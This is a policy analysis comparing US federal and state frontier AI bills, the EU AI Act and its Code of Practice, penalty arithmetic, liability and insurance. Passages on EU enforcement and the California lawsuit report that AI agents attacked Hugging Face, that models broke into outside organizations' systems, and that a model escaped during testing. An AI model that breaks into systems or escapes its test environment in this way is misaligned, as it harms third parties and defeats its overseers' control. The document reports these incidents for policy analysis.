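The federal replacements for these two laws were weak. Smaller developers would no longer have had to disclose anything about training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have written voluntary standards on watermarks, so part of SB 942, a binding law, would have become an industry standard.

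The July bill dropped the disputed phrase. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Neither AB 2013 nor SB 942 deals with catastrophic risk, so both would probably survive. Trahan's summary lists laws already passed in California, New York and Illinois as targets, so the word "new" could mislead. The bill would also prevent Massachusetts from requiring its own evaluators.

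On paper, the July bill would impose more obligations on developers than any of the three state laws. But the states would be relying on an office that does not exist yet. If the Under Secretary wrote weak rules or licensed nobody, the states could not make up for it with their own rules, and the July text set no date for restoring their powers.

### Objections from several sides

House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups attacked it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Twelve days later, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. They warned that it would limit their ability to act while AI advanced quickly, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)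 reported.

In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She thought states would lose child safety, civil rights and consumer laws for nothing in return. That overstates the case, since the draft preserved general laws on civil rights, privacy and work and imposed real duties on frontier developers. Her argument is stronger when applied to future state laws aimed specifically at how companies build AI. Bullock reached a similar but more balanced conclusion, that the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but its preemption was so broad that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

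Parts of the industry also objected, the Examiner reported. Trade groups had just fought Illinois's compliance audit, and a verifier who judges the danger itself, rather than compliance, gives them more to oppose. Supporters of preemption also had to accept that they could not get it alone. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, wrote that displacing state laws would take a deal between the parties even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

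Narrowing the clause in July won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in another release on Capitol Releases. Sponsors tend to quote supporters in their press releases, and AVERI has an interest in auditing, but Purser had expressed concerns about the June draft.

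Safety groups still found gaps. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The June draft had protected them from retaliation, but the July bill did not. The group also objected that preemption had become permanent and that developers would still decide whether to release a model. The emergency power limits that discretion, but only for the most urgent dangers.

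### From a ceiling to a floor

Subramanyam had wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it that month as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans, including the bill's two lead sponsors, urged House leaders to act on AI bills before "true catastrophes occur", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

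Democrats then won the House in the November midterms. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The main change was "floor preemption". The act would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave stronger ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

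A federal floor would meet Haworth's objection and let Massachusetts go further than Congress, but it would also start a dispute over which laws count as more protective. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than the July bill's 72 hours, but California protects whistleblowers and the July bill did not. If courts compared the laws provision by provision, California would lose its deadline and keep its whistleblower rules. If they compared whole statutes, judges might disagree about whether to uphold all of California's SB 53 or strike it all down.

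The revision also removes much of what companies and Republicans were to receive. In July Obernolte's office had promised a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. If the federal law sets only a minimum, companies would have to follow it and also check every state for stricter terms. They would still benefit, because the minimum would raise standards in the states with the weakest protections and hold rivals everywhere to the same basic duties. That may matter more than reduced paperwork to a careful developer worried about a careless competitor.

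Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would outlaw AI that is superintelligent or has certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would keep building stronger models but be expected to show that each is worth the risk. The Sanders-Casar bill would stop them from building the strongest ones, so the companies' own frameworks would matter far less. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

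All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. A new version then needs a majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and the signature of President Trump, who wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". A uniform standard like July's would suit him better than the other proposals but has to overcome opposition from Democrats who prefer to protect state laws. Trahan's floor should find more support among House Democrats, but it still needs Republican votes in the Senate and a president willing to leave stricter state laws in place. The Sanders and Casar ban needs the same votes but would appeal much less to the industry or the White House. Without Trump's signature, any of them would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate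 if every member voted.

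## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, while Congress was still debating its first law on frontier AI. The Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters, so it binds OpenAI and Google as well as European firms. Legislators wrote broad duties into it and left most of the technical detail to European standards for high-risk uses of AI and a code of practice for general-purpose models, both of which industry helps to write.

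The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It based its approach on EU product safety law (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. Most other AI has light duties or none. Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models late in the negotiations.

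### From a legal duty to a CE mark

Suppose a Dutch company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. From 2 December 2027, the company will have to manage the software's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and train it on suitable data. It will also have to keep technical records, give employers clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and make sure the software is accurate and secure.

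The Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative". If a company's hiring program shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women, the Act has no rule for deciding whether that gap is too large or how many CVs the company should have tested. A technical standard can settle much of this by specifying what to measure, how large a sample to use, and what to do about a gap.

Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request. Experts, many of them company employees, negotiate the text in committee. If the Commission finds that a finished standard matches the Act, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers, as toy makers are when they follow EN 71.

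A company that makes hiring software checks its own compliance. It signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. Some other high-risk products, such as many medical devices, need approval from an outside body. Employers who use hiring software must have a competent person oversee it and tell applicants that it is being used.

A national authority can still investigate and show that the program breaks the rules. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small companies, so this company could be fined at most €120,000.

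### Why the standards came late

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, on how AI companies manage quality, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in preparation.

The standards were late partly because the Commission requested them more than a year before the Act was final, so the committees were writing detailed rules for a law that legislators were still changing. Standards for AI were also harder to write than standards for toys. Existing international standards on AI mostly helped an organization manage risks to itself, while the Act protects other people from what the organization sells. Engineers had little experience turning a right such as non-discrimination into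 a test. Committees also work by consensus, which is slow when members disagree. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and allowed some standards to skip a final vote.

A company can comply without a standard, but it has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means and hope the authorities agree. A large firm can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, but the 60-person company may not be able to afford them.

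National governments were also late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their enforcement contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new deadlines

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published that November, proposed postponing the high-risk rules until the Commission had confirmed that standards or similar help were ready, with a final cut-off date. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. They had expected to agree in April 2026, but a dispute over products that EU safety law already covers delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of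 Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
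| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-made content | In force since August 2026, though some older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

Legislators conceded that some of industry's complaints were right. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official name, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and slow national preparations. It also acknowledges that companies could not tell from the original definition whether their AI was a "safety component" of a product, and therefore high-risk. The new definition excludes AI that only adds convenience or improves performance.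 Legislators also softened a duty to train staff in AI, partly because of its cost to smaller firms.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus's changes are "more cosmetic than real". The Omnibus left most of the high-risk duties in place, but they should be cheaper to meet if the missing standards arrive in time, because companies will know what the authorities expect. The delay also benefited companies that had done nothing, while those that prepared for August 2026 had spent money early. Some companies may now wait for another postponement.

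### A separate route for general-purpose models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give businesses that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. (Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.)

Developers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk, but a developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model does not. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

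These duties are as broad as the ones for hiring software, and no European standard specifies how to meet them. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for one to be written. The Act provided for a code of practice to supply this detail in the meantime.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the Code from September 2024. About a thousand companies, academics, campaign groups and others commented on three drafts. Model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, which some campaigners saw as privileged access. The December 2024 draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess, but the next draft made assessing it optional. The Code was due by May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

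### What the safety chapter requires

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a safety framework and assess each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people.

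After training a new model, a signatory compares the test results with risk levels it defined in advance, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has promised not to go ahead. Before release, the company normally sends a report with its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Outside evaluators must usually test the model as well, unless the company can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or cannot find qualified evaluators.

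Signatories also accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They have two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms.

California's SB 53 resembles this chapter, but the Code goes further by committing companies to hold back a model whose risk they find unacceptable, though each company still decides what counts as acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this much discretion, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents. They also find that the Code requires extensive measures against malicious use of agents, which the Act itself barely covers.

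### What signing gains a company, and who signed

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's duties, but not a presumption of conformity, which only a European standard can provide. The Commission said it would concentrate on whether signatories kept to the Code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove that its own methods satisfy them, and it can expect more questions.

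By the start of August 2025, 26 organizations had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Meta complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit, since the Act's article on systemic risk doesn't include the Code's four named dangers or its two-day deadline. But some document had to turn "assess and mitigate" into steps a company could follow, and Meta could still propose different ones.

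### Lobbying over the Act

Companies had been trying to narrow the rules for years. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3, its most capable model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for the most general models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Two European start-ups, Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had warned their governments that strict rules would stop them from catching up with American rivals. The proposal failed, although the final deal reserved the heaviest duties for the largest models.

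The American government also opposed the EU's rules after President Trump returned to office. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission that April to oppose the Code. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause because the standards were missing. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, but the duties for general-purpose models started on time. Mistral signed the Code within weeks of asking for the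 pause.

This difference suggests that the missing standards mattered more than pressure alone. American companies and officials had focused their lobbying on the model duties, whose deadlines did not move. Industry won a delay where it could point to a failure the Commission had to admit. The lobbying may still have weakened the Code, but the timetable is not evidence of that either way.

### Experts on self-regulation

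Before work on the Code began, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked specialists how far the EU should rely on industry to write its own rules. Their study, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that is meant to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. They invited 203 experts and ran two rounds between April and June 2024. Twenty-nine people took part, mainly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Three came from industry, and only one of them answered in the second round.

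That round included a question on whether EU policy "should continue to rely on industry self-regulation" through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. Of those who answered, 45% disagreed, 35% strongly disagreed, 10% were neutral and 10% agreed. One respondent pointed to Britain, where developers had promised testers early access to models but, in the respondent's view, had not provided it.

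The panel included so few people from industry that the result is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. The question also treated standards and conformity assessments as self-regulation, although in the AI Act they support legal duties that a public authority enforces. When asked what would keep the Act useful as AI changed, 55% of the same panel still rated the standards process with industry as important. But 84% rated giving the AI Office and national authorities enough resources as important, the highest score of any option.

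### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and order changes. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

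The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them (TIC's en la Web (2026), in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*), so the unit had about one employee per company. Some questions were about safety, while others were about copyright and went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or not published a summary of their training data.

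The hardest questions concerned the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model that had got into the systems of three outside organizations. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog post. OpenAI had signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The deadline seems to cover the attack, though OpenAI could argue that it applies only to breaches of OpenAI's own security.

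On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. By early December it was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), but none had opened yet, and the Commission had not fined any developer under these rules.

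Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release, but the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks that stem from development. The answer may therefore depend on whether the escaped agents ran on a model that was already on sale in Europe, and the Commission declined to say which versions were available there.

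The question also affects Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). If the narrower reading is right, the Commission could do little about a dangerous model until its developer put it on the market, even if the model had already attacked someone from inside the laboratory.

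## What standards do better, what statutes do better, and how the laws combine them

The European Union and the American states leave most technical detail to companies or standards bodies. Their laws differ more in who checks the work and what a company can lose by doing it badly. The table uses the July 2026 text of the federal bill and the original version of Colorado's law.

| Case | Who writes the detailed rule | Who checks | What triggers a penalty | Largest penalty | How the rule changes |
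|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company | The company and reviewers it chooses | Nothing | None | The company rewrites it |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The company, under a duty of reasonable care | Yearly auditor, attorney general | Harm or an imminent threat | 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | An agency updates the computing thresholds |
| California's SB 53 | The company | Attorney general, with no routine check | Breaking its own framework, missing reports, misleading statements | $1 million per violation | The company revises its framework; the legislature amends the law |
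| New York's RAISE Act | The company, "in detail" | New state office, attorney general | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in California, and the new office can write rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company | Yearly auditor it hires, attorney general | As in California, or skipping the audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in California |
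| Colorado's 2024 law (replaced) | NIST or another standards body, for companies that want the defence | The company's own reviews, attorney general | Breaking a legal duty without a valid defence | $20,000 per violation | Standards bodies revise their texts; the legislature amends the law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The company, above a federal minimum | Yearly auditor, and a licensed verifier for the largest | Breaking its framework or the bill's duties | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | The Under Secretary reviews the minimum every year |
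| EU, high-risk uses | CEN and CENELEC | Usually the company, then national authorities | Breaking the Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Standards bodies revise their texts; EU legislators amend the Act |
| EU, general-purpose models | The Code's drafters, then the company | AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | Breaking the Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover | The AI Office can add smaller models; a European standard could replace the Code |

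### Four ways to give a standard legal force

Suppose a developer tests a model for hacking ability and releases it, and a criminal then uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. California, New York and Illinois enforce the developer's own framework, so a court there would decide only whether the developer ran the tests it had promised.

A law can instead impose a general duty to prevent a harm, but give developers a legal defence if they prove that they met a recognised standard. Colorado's first AI law worked roughly like this for discrimination. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* describes a proposal to limit the liability of developers who can document a genuine effort to meet standards set by independent evaluators. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, likes the voluntary approach but warns legislators against deciding too early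 who certifies that an effort is genuine.

If a standard carries a presumption of conformity, the authorities would have to show that a developer that met the standard still broke the law. The EU plans this presumption for high-risk AI but does not attach it to its Code of Practice.

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers could start work without a finished standard. A verifier would judge the developer's precautions at least every six months, so a review might take place before the hospital lost its computers.

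The damage a poor standard does depends on the method. A weak framework protects the company that wrote it, while a weak recognised standard can protect every company that follows it. A presumption is safer because an authority can still rebut it. A verifier can reject a weak framework, but only if the verifier is competent and willing to upset a client.

### Speed against stability

Company policies change fastest. Anthropic, for example, issued eight versions of its policy in under three years. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis, but only the legislature can adopt them. Agencies can be slow too. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident,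 as the Institute for Security and Technology points out. Formal standards are no quicker. The EU's standards bodies, for instance, missed two deadlines.

Fast revision also makes it easy to weaken commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company logs its changes. SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to publish their reasons for material changes.

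Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. This approach works only if the state receives the evidence. California officials did not think OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which was probably the most informative incident of the law's first year.

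### Expertise against independence

Developers know the most about their models and have the most to gain from a favourable test result. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that under voluntary commitments, companies define safety, test themselves and interpret the results. Internal checks are also weak. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

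Ziosi and colleagues want companies to design the safety practices and government to verify them. But verification takes experts, and governments recruit them from the same small group as companies do. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports.

A statute can give independent experts money and access, though it cannot create them. New York will charge developers for the office that oversees them, and Illinois will let auditors read unredacted documents. Even a mandatory check may achieve little if the agency responsible has too few staff. Under OpenAI's plan for a federal law, a government agency would test models before release, but it could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes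 that the check would bind companies only to the extent that the agency had the capacity to carry it out.

### Flexibility against certainty

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex shows the benefits and drawbacks of flexible rules. OpenAI treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity and turned on the matching safeguards without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. A rule that required proof might have delayed those safeguards. But the framework's loose wording made it possible to dispute whether it required OpenAI to do more.

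Precise rules can fail too, as California's definition of an incident and xAI's pass mark for lying showed. Precision seems most useful for things people can count or date, such as reporting deadlines, required signatures and the number of models tested. Judgements about how dangerous a model is need more flexible rules and review by someone other than the developer.

### Wide adoption against strictness

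All nine frameworks that CSIS compared call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. Stricter provisions have spread less. None of the newer state bills that CSIS studied includes the shutdown mechanism from SB 1047, and legislators in several states have added outside checks and then removed them.

Voluntary schemes are especially vulnerable because a company can decline to make a strict promise it dislikes. The Seoul commitments, for example, let each company decide most of the content of its framework. By late 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues scored from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The scores show that a company can promise little and still take part, but they compare the written frameworks with the practices of much older industries and don't measure how carefully companies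 behave.

The EU partly avoids this trade-off. Its Code is stricter than the Seoul text, but a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has the same legal duties. The EU's lower compute threshold also covers more models than the American one. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations and about 15 more above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Those figures omit models whose training compute nobody has estimated.

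### The incentive to promise less

Suppose one developer promises to run five named tests on every model and to delay release if any result crosses a stated limit. A rival promises to test "as appropriate" and says it "may consider" a delay. If both skip the same named test, the first developer has violated SB 53 and the second probably has not, even if the first is more careful in every other respect.

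Stelling and colleagues found phrases like the rival's in most frameworks, often attached to the most important decisions, such as pausing development. They published their study before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not cause the vague wording, but it gives companies a reason to keep it. Anthropic has kept its more ambitious policy separate from the framework it wrote for SB 53, which is consistent with this incentive, though the company might have other reasons.

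Larger fines make the problem worse. If a precise promise has a one-in-50 chance of leading to a $1 million fine, it costs the company $20,000 on average. If the fine is $1.5 billion, the same promise costs $30 million, and the company's lawyers will probably want to delete it.

Minimum standards would remove much of this choice. ARI wants to let a federal agency turn the industry's best practices into minimum safety measures. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the strongest practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. A regulator who chose from those practices could answer the complaint that they are impossible, because at least one company has already committed to each.

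If a law copied industry standards, a public authority would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. No company scored 25% or more for defining the risk it would tolerate, and several judge their risk by comparison with competitors, so standards could decline together. Companies would still have a reason to promise nothing above the minimum. Legislators could weaken that incentive by fining breaches of the minimum and requiring only a public explanation when a company abandons a more ambitious promise.

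### When a fine deters

As in the two-company game, a fine deters a company when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. A $1 million fine equals about 17.5 hours of sales for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but about 10.5 minutes for one with $50 billion.

Suppose skipping a safety test lets each company release a model early and gain 1% of its annual revenue, which is $5 million for the smaller company and $500 million for the larger one. The table shows how likely the penalty has to be for skipping the test to lose money on average, treating euros and dollars as equal.

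| Maximum penalty | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | Does not deter even if certain | Does not deter even if certain |
| $1 million a day for a year ($365 million) | Deters above a 1.4% chance | Does not deter even if certain |
| 3% of turnover | $15 million; deters above a 33% chance | $1.5 billion; deters above a 33% chance |

A fixed fine weighs less on a company as it grows, while a fine set as a share of turnover rises with the company's revenue. The daily fine is severe for the smaller company but still too small for the larger one. It reaches $365 million only if the violation lasts all year, and a company that corrects the fault after 30 days owes at most $30 million.

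State prosecutors might multiply the smaller fines by counting several violations. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws, unlike the federal draft, do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day. Even so, a prosecutor would need more than 500 violations at $1 million each for the fines to exceed the larger company's gain.

The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that real accountability needs institutions that can investigate concerns and trace harm to particular decisions. Illinois's audits should help with this, but even if a $3 million fine were guaranteed, it would not outweigh either company's gain in this example.

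### Court orders, lawsuits and reputation

California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks remedies beyond the fines in SB 53. The attorney general wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An order to change how a company tests its models could cost the company far more than a $1 million fine, and would also apply to future models.

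Taking away a company's gain deters it only when detection is nearly certain or a substantial penalty is added. If the larger company in the arithmetic above has an even chance of escaping detection, it keeps $500 million half the time, and the other half it returns the $500 million and pays a $1 million fine. On average it comes out almost $250 million ahead.

Concern for its reputation can push a company to act before any court rules. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. But a coalition of 15 states was also demanding answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, so it is hard to separate fear of losing customers from fear of prosecutors. Public pressure also has limits. The California Attorney General's office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas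 mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

### Making developers pay for harm

Strict liability would make a developer pay for the harm its models cause, however careful it had been. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers would then ask what makes a system safe, rather than which requirements they must meet to satisfy a prosecutor. It also responds to the objection that liability would slow innovation, arguing that a model expected to do more good than harm should still be profitable after its developer pays for the harm. That reply is not quite complete, because a developer would pay for all the harm but could not collect all the benefits its model brings to society.

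A precaution that costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.5% saves $25 million in expected damages. A developer that must pay those damages in full will take it, even if no standard mentions it. But a developer with only $1 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $5 million, and it does better by taking the risk. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and the problem is most serious for catastrophic risks.

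### When insurance might regulate

Insurance could make more money available to compensate people harmed by AI. It could also press developers to follow standards, because an insurer can refuse to cover those that don't, charge more for risky behavior, inspect the company, and decline to pay if it broke the policy's terms. The danger is moral hazard, where a company takes less care because someone else pays for its accidents.

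In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this loss of care. Insurance has the most potential where companies are already too careless because they could not pay for a disaster, face intense competition or are overconfident. Whether insurers then reduce harm depends on the kind of company, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that hurt people who are not customers, because customers' choices do little to prevent those.

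Trout finds these conditions in frontier AI but doubts that the market will produce useful insurance by itself. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout therefore proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks only. It would be designed to create one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which the insured companies own together. Developers could not meet this requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for its rivals' disasters, so it would have a reason to insist that they take care too.

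Trout's employer underwrites AI risks, so it could benefit from the proposal. But the proposal does address a weakness in the FRONTIER Act. The act's verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over models they had assessed, whereas an insurer that misjudged a model would lose its own money.

The size of a possible catastrophe is harder to overcome. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups, Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite one. Like a developer with too few assets, an insurer has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it could pay. Legislators would have to decide how much insurance to require and who would pay for damage above that amount.

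## Why modest safety rules met such strong opposition

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly require large developers to do what several of them already did, and a $1 million fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Companies and trade associations still fought most of these bills. One governor vetoed the first bill, and another insisted on weakening the RAISE Act. Political economists have studied such fights since the 1960s, and three of their theories make different predictions about a rule that costs a few companies a little and protects everyone from an uncertain harm.

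### Few losers and many winners

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Someone in a large group who joins a campaign gives up their own time and money for a tiny share of the benefit, which they would get anyway if others did the work. Large groups tend to stay unorganized unless something forces people to join or rewards them separately for joining. A small group of large companies has less trouble, because one company may gain enough from a change in the law to justify paying for all the lobbying itself.

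OpenStax's textbook chapter *Special Interest Politics* describes a hypothetical clean-air rule that would cost ten companies $8 million each and be worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. The benefits would total $3.4 billion and the costs $80 million, but the companies would lobby much harder because each has far more at stake than any one citizen.

Suppose an AI safety law costs five developers $12 million a year each and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The expected benefit is $1 billion a year, almost 17 times the cost, but only about $3 per American. That estimate also depends on a probability nobody can measure. Someone who thinks the law cuts the chance by only one in 100,000 would put the benefit at $10 million a year, and could reasonably oppose a law that costs $60 million.

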